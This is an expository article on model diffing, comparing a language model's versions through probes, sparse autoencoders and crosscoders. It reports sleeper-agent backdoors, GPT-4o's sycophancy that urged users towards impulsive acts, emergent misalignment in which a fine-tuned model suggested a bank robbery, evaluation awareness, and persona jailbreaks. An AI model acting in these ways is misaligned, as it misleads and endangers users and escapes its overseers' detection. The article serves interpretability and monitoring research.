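# Comparing versions of a language model with interpretability tools: probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

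## What it means to compare two versions of a model from the inside

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two language models to find and explain how the models differ. The two are usually versions of one model, before and after further training. The name comes from software, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Developers mostly test a new model by its outputs, whereas model diffing examines the numbers a model computes on the way to an output. It therefore needs some account of what those numbers mean.

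### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of (in large models) several thousand numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as a sum:

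$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention adds its output. The running total $h$ is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Researchers also record activations at other points, such as the output of an MLP. Running two versions of a model on the same text produces a pair of activations for every token at every layer, and these pairs are the data for a diff.

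Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a single number in an activation rarely means much, and researchers look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$ in the space of activations, and the dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. This is possible because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for vastly more *almost* perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, and concepts along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other only a little.

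Both are still hypotheses. Barez and colleagues cite the wide success of linear methods as evidence for the first, but they also list concepts that models represent in nonlinear ways, and they point out that neurons with several meanings can arise without superposition. A diff based on directions could therefore miss a change in some nonlinear structure entirely.

### Probes and steering

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that reads one chosen concept from activations:

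$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the model's activations on them, and adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions match the labels. For a yes-or-no concept, $g$ converts the score into a probability. For example, suppose a toy two-dimensional activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the probe has $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -4$. The dot product is 5, the score is 1, and the probability is about 0.73.

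A probe takes little compute, but somebody has to name the concept first. Its accuracy is also easy to over-interpret. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it, and the probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much of the accuracy remains. These problems matter less when the goal is only detection. The survey gives the example of "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for them from generic contrasts, such as answering yes or no when asked whether the assistant is doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input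 scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

To find out whether a direction matters to behaviour, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

and watch how the output changes. The vector $v$ can be a probe's weights, or the average activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. If a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it, the direction has a causal influence. It need not be the whole mechanism. One vector can disturb several concepts at once, and a vector that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another.

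### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can write a probe for a change that nobody has thought of. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get the list of concepts from the model itself. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors out of a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, with an activation strength that varies from token to token and a fixed decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the sum. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes the strength of feature $i$ as

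$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the decoder vectors $d_i$ and a constant offset $b$:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

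The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each strength is multiplied by the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its activation strengths and lengthening its decoder vectors to match, without becoming any sparser.

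The toy activation $h = (3, 4)$ illustrates both terms of the loss. Suppose the dictionary has three features in two dimensions, a small case of superposition, with decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no decoder offset. Let the encoder weights be $(1, -1)$, $(-1.5, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with offsets 0, 0 and −2.2. The first two features come out at −1 and −0.5, so ReLU sets them to zero. The third has strength $3 + 4 - 2.2 = 4.8$. The reconstruction is $4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84)$, which differs from $h$ by $(0.12, 0.16)$, a squared error of 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty is $0.4 \times 4.8 = 1.92$ and the loss is $0.04 + 1.92 = 1.96$.

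Comparing this answer with two alternatives shows why training would settle near it. Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features rebuild the activation perfectly, but give a loss of $0.4 \times 7 = 2.8$, so the penalty favours one feature over two. A strength of exactly 5 on the third feature also rebuilds it perfectly, but gives a loss of 2.0, still slightly more than 1.96. The L1 penalty thus pulls strengths below their true values even when the SAE uses the right feature. To avoid this shrinkage, many later dictionaries replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of training data and sets the rest to zero.

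Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is high for so few active features, but a difference between two models could lie in the unexplained variance, which was as much as 35%. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

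### Which models researchers compare, and why

The closest pairs are two checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in one training run. Another pair is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model that developers make by training it further (fine-tuning) to act as an assistant. A third kind of pair is two successive releases of a product. *Diff Mining* (2026) argues for diffing on the grounds that new releases are often refined versions of earlier ones. The most distant pairs have different architectures and come from different developers. Their activations may differ in length, and they may divide text into different tokens.

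*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. First, commercial models go through a great deal of fine-tuning, and developers would like to compare its effects. Second, many theoretical arguments about AI risk place the danger in fine-tuning, especially in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well.

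The argument that a diff should be easier than a full analysis comes from programming. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) contrasts auditing a million lines of code with reviewing the 50 lines that an update changed. If fine-tuning leaves most of a model's structure in place, an auditor who already trusts the old version can likewise focus on what is new. This saves time only if the list of differences is short and readable, but Anthropic concedes that one diff can turn up thousands of features, few of which may matter.

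The other half of the argument is that developers' standard evaluations miss unexpected shifts between revisions, because they cover only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, 2026). OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

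According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the earlier version. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

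Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, write that a diff "could have hypothetically flagged" the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and Anthropic, presenting the same work, calls this possible. Their experiments did not test this, because they compared four open-weight models rather than the two versions of GPT-4o. The danger was also not entirely unknown. People at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so an ordinary test for it might have been enough, and the company has since begun to add one. OpenAI also overruled the warning it got from its own testers, and it might have overruled a worrying feature in a diff too. Model diffing has nonetheless been used in practice. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic used diffing to follow how the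 model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

### From similarity scores to feature diffs

Researchers compared the insides of neural networks long before this. The earliest example Lindsey and colleagues know of is a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell, who measured the distances between each network's representations of different inputs and compared those distances across networks. Around 2015, researchers introduced model stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a small translation layer. If the combined network still works, the two networks represent their inputs in similar ways. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which finds combinations of neurons in one network that correlate with combinations in the other and summarizes the correlations as a measure of similarity.

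Much of this work asked whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations. A single score is a sensible way to answer that question, but it is nearly useless to an auditor. If two models agree on a million features and differ in one that controls flattery, an average over the whole representation would barely change, and it would not identify which feature differed. Measures like SVCCA are also designed to ignore linear transformations. Doubling the strength of one direction is a linear transformation, so if fine-tuning did only that, a measure that ignores all such transformations would give the two models a perfect score, even though the change might be exactly what the auditor was looking for.

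Researchers wanted a finer comparison before these tools existed. Lindsey and colleagues credit OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that included Chris Olah, with formulating the diffing problem in 2018. According to GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing*, the phrase "model diffing" comes from a forum post by Evan Hubinger, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Hubinger described the aim as a systematic comparison of models in terms of "high-level concepts and abstractions", and suggested that an overseer could use it to follow a model through training. He also described an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly modifies a network and another must work out the modification using only interpretability tools.

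The Clarity team lacked a large stock of readable units to compare. Templeton and colleagues provided one for a commercial model in May 2024 with their dictionaries, and that October Lindsey and colleagues published the first results from a dictionary trained on two models together.

A tool can line up two versions of a program and mark the differences because both are written in the same characters, but the internal representations of two models don't come aligned in this way. This problem has shaped all the methods since. Barez and colleagues note that even checkpoints of a single run may represent the same concept along different directions, in which case a feature from one can't be automatically matched to a feature in the other.

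Researchers have tried five ways around this. The easiest is to train one probe or dictionary and apply it unchanged to both versions, which assumes that its directions mean the same thing in each. A second method avoids that assumption by training a separate dictionary on each model and then matching similar features. In a third, researchers fine-tune the old version's dictionary along with the model, so that each feature keeps its identity while its direction moves. A fourth uses a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once, in which each feature has a shared activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. The fifth uses a diff-SAE, which researchers train only on one model's activations minus the other's, so that it leaves out what the two models have in common.

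## Using one probe or dictionary on two checkpoints

In the simplest comparison, a researcher runs checkpoints A and B on the same text and applies one probe or dictionary, trained on A and then frozen, to the activations of both. If a probe for flattery gives higher scores on B's activations than on A's, this suggests that training made B represent flattery more strongly.

That conclusion can be wrong. A probe's score is a dot product plus an offset, so the change in its reading on one text is

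$$(w \cdot h_B + b) - (w \cdot h_A + b) = w \cdot (h_B - h_A).$$

Only the part of the change along $w$ affects the score. If training moved flattery to another direction, the score may drop even if B represents flattery as clearly as A did.

Giving both checkpoints the same text also takes some care, because chat models normally receive prompts wrapped in special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and base models have no such format. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports an experiment on reusing probes in which every model received the raw prompt. This made the tokens match exactly, but the chat models ran outside their usual format.

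### Lost, moved or unchanged

To find out why a reading changed, the researcher trains a second probe on B with the same texts and labels. The researcher can then distinguish the possible explanations using the old probe's accuracy on B, the new probe's accuracy on B, and the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

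| The concept in B | Old probe on B | New probe on B | Cosine between the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | accurate | accurate | high |
| Moved to another direction | inaccurate | accurate | low |
| Lost | inaccurate | inaccurate | uninformative |

Suppose a probe is 92% accurate on A and 70% accurate when reused on B, while a new probe trained on B reaches 92%. The information is still in B, but the old probe no longer lines up with it. In an idealized case, the accuracies determine the angle between the old probe and the best direction on B. Assume the activations with and without the concept form two round clouds of equal spread, with centres $d'$ apart in units of that spread. A threshold midway between them gives an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An accuracy of 92% then corresponds to $d' = 2.81$ and 70% to $d' = 1.05$. Turning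 a probe away from the best direction by an angle $\theta$ multiplies $d'$ by $\cos\theta$, so $\cos\theta$ should be about 0.37 and $\theta$ about 68°.

If the measured cosine were 0.98, rotation could not explain the drop. Training may have shifted all of B's activations by a similar amount, moving both classes past the old threshold. Resetting the threshold would fix that, and most studies avoid the problem by reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. If the new probe had also reached only 70%, a linear probe could no longer fully recover the concept at that layer.

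Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning moves a concept's representation or leaves it in place. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related concepts on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and reapplied them after twelve kinds of update. After quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of the tests. It fell that far in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and in 54% after LoRA on an already quantized model. Duan then retrained the probes in 42 cases, and the new ones recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate set of tests, Duan repaired the old probes without labels by fitting a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, using the same prompts in both.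 This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, which would not have been possible if fine-tuning had erased the information.

How much a probe degrades depends heavily on the concept it detects. In Duan's tests, probes for personal data had large drops 57% of the time, but probes that separate requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes had them only 8% of the time. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also found differences between concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. A truthfulness probe trained on the base model scored within about four percentage points of the chat model's own probe on six datasets, and sometimes higher. But the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the chat model's. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless prompt in the test, while adding the base model's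 direction made it refuse only 8%.

Tsatsos trained probes to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed little, by between −0.011 and +0.027. The choice of concept may account for much of the disagreement with Duan. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which the safe ones contain the same alarming words as the unsafe ones ("How can I kill a Python process?"), and Duan's most robust probe also used XSTest. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.1 points after the model was fine-tuned on just 256 examples of refusals.

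The cosine is the weakest of the three measurements. Tsatsos also computed, for each model, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and found that it had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. Under the idealized assumptions above, a 30° rotation leaves 87% of the separation between the classes, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The reused probes on the reasoning models did better than this formula predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so had no effect on its score. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

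Two probes trained on different samples from one model will have somewhat different weights, so judging whether a cosine between two models' probes is low requires knowing how much probes from a single model vary. A sensible baseline is the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of A's data. Cosines are easier to interpret relative to one another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested, across the training stages of the Olmo models. The base model's probe had a cosine of 0.72 with the probes from the three later stages in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one, while the later probes had cosines of 0.998 or more with each other. So the direction changed during the first stage of fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. These cosines don't show whether the base model's probe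 would have failed on the later models.

Sometimes retraining a probe recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list pairing names with tasks, then some filler, then a question about one name's task, and trained probes to read the right answer from the last token's activation. Over the course of reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Retraining recovered about half of the loss, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating that half as rotation and the other half as lost information.

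*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives a clearer example of lost information. It describes a training objective that pulled a model's activations towards what a probe could reconstruct from them. This removed whatever the probe could not recover, and freshly trained probes lost accuracy too. In the same paper, frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Undoing a rotation restored only about half of their accuracy. Full recovery needed a map that also stretched or skewed the space, so it is a simplification to say that the information "moved to another direction".

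### What a retrained probe can and cannot establish

The verdict "moved" depends on the new probe, which has thousands of weights and often only a few hundred labelled texts to train on, so it may learn the task itself from whatever the activations contain. The random-label check from the previous section measures how much it does this. In the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it throughout, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorizing words. Suppose, in the invented example, that the new probe on B gets 92% on the real labels and a probe of the same kind gets 55% on a control task with two labels. The gap of 37 points is good evidence that B's activations make the concept easy to read. If the control score were 90%, the new probe's success would be very weak evidence about B.

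A probe that passes a control task may still rely on particular words that correlate with the real labels. This matters more when comparing models, because both models receive the same text. A probe that had only learned to detect alarming vocabulary would transfer well from A to B, even if B's representation of harm had changed completely. Training a classifier on the text alone shows how much the probe adds. On XSTest, Tsatsos's text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On a second set of prompts, the classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, and at their default threshold the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded dangerous. This suggests that the probes transferred well partly because they detected wording that sounds harmful.

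Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their fine-tuned versions. One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Fine-tuning made the answers worse on average. In a second task, judging whether negated statements are true, probes were at or near the maximum score in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and fine-tuning fixed this. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline in the first task or the improvement in the second.

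A probe that succeeds where the model fails does not prove that the model loses the information on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1, and a model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, but gives answer 1 a score of −1 when 1 is right and −2 when 1 is wrong. The model picks 0 every time. A probe on the activations could be right in every case where the model errs, but the output still contains the information, because the score for answer 1 shows which answer is right.

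### Reusing a dictionary

With a sparse autoencoder, the same procedure covers concepts that nobody has named in advance. The researcher passes both models' activations through A's dictionary and compares how often and how strongly each feature is active. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a fixed dictionary to look for changed features. The comparison makes sense only if the dictionary still describes B, which researchers usually check by measuring how well it reconstructs B's activations.

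Kissane and colleagues ran this check in 2024 on three pairs of base and chat models. They trained a dictionary on a middle layer of each model, replaced the chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The chat version of Mistral-7B had a prediction loss of 1.70 on ordinary text, and 10.37 when the layer's activations were set to zero. With reconstructions from the base model's dictionary, the loss was 1.80, so the dictionary recovered $(10.37 - 1.80)/(10.37 - 1.70)$, or 98.85%, of the gap. Tsatsos notes that the chat model's own dictionary did only slightly better, at 99.01%, and that the result did not hold for Gemma v1 2B.

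| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| | base model | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| | base model | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| | base model | 25.32% | −1,499% |

Even a poor reconstruction can score well on loss recovered, because the measure compares it with zeroing a whole layer, which is extremely destructive. Variance explained fell noticeably in all three pairs. For Gemma it was negative, meaning that the reconstructions were much further from the activations than a constant guess would have been. The weights of Gemma's base and chat models are unusually far apart. Kissane and colleagues also excluded activations with abnormally large norms because the dictionaries failed on them. These made up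 less than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at tokens that open a text or start a new line. With them included, the base dictionary explained only 32.2% of the variance in Mistral's chat model.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six newer pairs from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, and none of them failed the way Gemma v1 did. They also found that switching the base model from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added a further 2–3%. Someone who compared the base model on web text with the chat model on conversations would therefore blame fine-tuning for an error that came mostly from the change of text.

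### Similar activations, different features

A dictionary can reconstruct B well and still give very different readings for it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four tasks and compared activations before and after, both directly and through a frozen dictionary with 262,144 features. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' raw activations was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. For the feature strengths, it was 0.874 and 0.557 at the same layers. (The paper's introduction gives 0.900 and 0.509.) The other tasks showed the same pattern, and the feature readings drifted further apart as training went on.

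Chopra takes this as evidence that stable activations mask "significant underlying semantic drift". That may be right, but part of the gap comes from how the dictionaries work. Chopra's dictionaries set a feature to zero whenever its strength is below a learned threshold. If the threshold is 2, a feature that slips from 2.05 to 1.95 is recorded as 0. Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries keep only the 100 strongest features for each token, so a small change in strength can also set a feature to zero.

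A small difference between two checkpoints' activations can produce a large difference in their dictionary features. For example, suppose a dictionary has two features that measure the activation along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and keeps only the stronger one. If checkpoint A's activation is $(3, 0.9)$, the strengths are 3 and 2.94, so the dictionary keeps the first feature. If checkpoint B's is $(3, 1.1)$, the strengths are 3 and 3.06, so it keeps the second. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but the resulting lists of feature strengths, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3.06)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.

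Chopra's feature readings exaggerate the change, while the raw cosines understate it. A cosine of 0.960 is an angle of 16°, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one has 28% of the new activation's length. Tsatsos also points out that a few coordinates with very large values dominate raw cosines in the residual stream. If those coordinates don't change, the cosine stays high even if the others do. The comparison also needs a baseline that measures how far the feature readings fall when A's activations are moved by the same amount in random directions. Only a larger fall than that would be evidence of something specific to training.

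Kissane's result and Chopra's are compatible, since good reconstruction doesn't require the same features. Galichin and colleagues observed both effects together. They examined the roughly one in seven tokens on which the base and chat models' activations had a cosine below 0.9. The base dictionary's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it captured a good part of what was particular to the chat model. But the overlap between the active features (those active in both models as a share of those active in either) was only 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, an overlap of one third means that the models share 50 and each has 50 that the other lacks. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active. Near-ties like the one in the toy case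 could also produce some of it, though these activations differed by at least 26°, which is not a small difference.

A single cosine similarity over the whole dictionary also doesn't show whether a change is spread across many features or concentrated in a few. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems mainly shifted a small subset of features. A concentrated change is more useful to an auditor, who can read a short list of features but can do little with knowing only that similarity fell to 0.557.

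### What the old dictionary has no entry for

A dictionary trained on A contains A's concepts. If B has learned a new concept, the dictionary has no feature for it, and comparing features can miss it. For example, we can give the activations from the previous section a third dimension that A never uses and the three-feature dictionary ignores. On some token, A's activation is $(3, 4, 0)$, while B's is $(3, 4, 2)$ because of a new concept. The dictionary activates the same single feature at 4.8 for both and reconstructs both as $(2.88, 3.84, 0)$, but the squared reconstruction error rises from 0.04 for A to 4.04 for B.

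A researcher who reuses a dictionary should therefore also compare the errors token by token. The mean error is not enough, because in this example it rises only from 0.04 to 0.044 if the new concept appears on one token in a thousand. Sorting the tokens by how much their error grew, and reading the texts where it grew most, can reveal the new concept. A larger error doesn't prove that there is a new concept, since it can also come from activations with abnormally large norms or from an old concept whose direction has rotated. A new concept also may not show up in the error. If its direction lies close to an existing decoder vector, it will activate that feature, and the diff will show an increase in the existing feature.

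This blind spot matters for Galichin and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than creating new ones. Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They took the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most to harmful prompts in the chat model, and combined their decoder vectors to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this approximation from the activations disabled refusal about as well as removing the real direction, which is good evidence that existing features play a part. But adding it to the activations on harmless prompts caused refusals only about half the time. Its cosine with the real direction was 0.51, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest may come from features outside the chosen 64 or from something the base model never had, and a dictionary trained only on the base model can't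 be used to tell which.

One way to capture features that emerge during training is to train the dictionary on activations from both checkpoints and then freeze it. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints from reinforcement learning on mathematics. They found a gradual change in about ten features, concentrated in the late layers. The pooled dictionary still gives each feature one direction for all checkpoints. A concept whose direction rotates far enough during training may therefore appear as two features, one fading while the other grows, which looks like a loss and a gain even though the concept is the same.

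## Ranking the features that changed and testing what they do

A frozen dictionary also lets a researcher rank individual features by how much they changed. The researcher runs both models on a chosen set of texts, averages each feature's activation in each model, and sorts the features by the difference. The researcher then works out what the top features represent and steers with them.

For a model $M$ and a set of texts $E$, the average activation of feature $i$ is

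$$Z_i^M = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} f_i(h^M_{x,t}),$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in text $x$ and $h^M_{x,t}$ is the model's activation at token $t$. The score is the change from checkpoint A to checkpoint B:

$$\Delta_i = Z_i^B - Z_i^A$$

A feature that is new in B gets the same score, an average of 0.1, whether it has a strength of 10 on only 1% of tokens or a strength of 0.1 on every token. To learn what a feature represents, researchers read the texts that activate it most and check which output tokens its decoder vector makes more likely. They often have a language model write a short label based on the texts. To test whether the feature causes B's new behaviour, they add its decoder vector to A's activations and see whether the behaviour appears, then subtract it from B's and see whether the behaviour goes away.

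### How the choice of texts shapes the ranking

A feature can rise in the ranking only if the chosen texts activate it in at least one of the models, so comparing the models on cooking questions probably won't reveal a change in how one of them handles blackmail.

The ranking also depends on which tokens the change is averaged over. Suppose each text has a 20-token prompt and a 180-token answer. After fine-tuning, feature P is stronger by 8 on the last token of the prompt and unchanged elsewhere, while feature Q is stronger by 0.1 on every token of the answer and unchanged on the prompt. Averaged over the whole text, the change is $8/200 = 0.04$ for P and $18/200 = 0.09$ for Q, so Q ranks higher. Averaged over the prompt alone, it is $8/20 = 0.4$ for P and 0 for Q, so P ranks higher.

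Answer tokens also introduce a confound if each model writes its own answers, because the two models then process different text. A model that has become sarcastic writes sarcastic answers, and its sarcasm features then respond to those words, as they might in any model that read them. This makes the change easy to spot but doesn't show what led the model to write that way. Prompt tokens come before the answer, so a change there can't be a reaction to the answer. Giving both models the same fixed answers also removes the confound.

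Finally, the researcher needs a suitable "before" model. A comparison with the original model includes everything that fine-tuning changed, such as a general shift towards the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model trained on harmful advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, so features that respond to medicine or law in general should roughly cancel out.

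### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI used this procedure to study emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with synthetic datasets of bad advice in eight fields (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

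To find what connected car maintenance to bank robbery, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, because they expected the representations that govern generalization to form during pretraining. They then applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, using texts from 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. When averaging the feature activations, they left out the system message, which gives the model standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

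Wang and colleagues ranked the features by their average increase over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried a range of strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features. The table gives their ranks on the 44 prompts and on examples from the fine-tuning data.

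| Feature | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic remarks in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Playing things down | 249 | 322 |
| Harsh reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Fictional conflict | 274 | outside the top 1,000 |
| Opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Other fiction and narration | 401 | 573 |
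| First-person narrative | 573 | outside the top 1,000 |

Only one of the ten was among the ten features that increased most, and four were in the top 100. Someone who read only the labels at the top of the list would have missed most of the features that mattered. The ranking was still useful because it cut 2.1 million candidates to 1,000, few enough to steer with one at a time.

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. In pretraining text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. In chats it responds to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering GPT-4o with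 the feature produced answers in the voice of a comically evil character.

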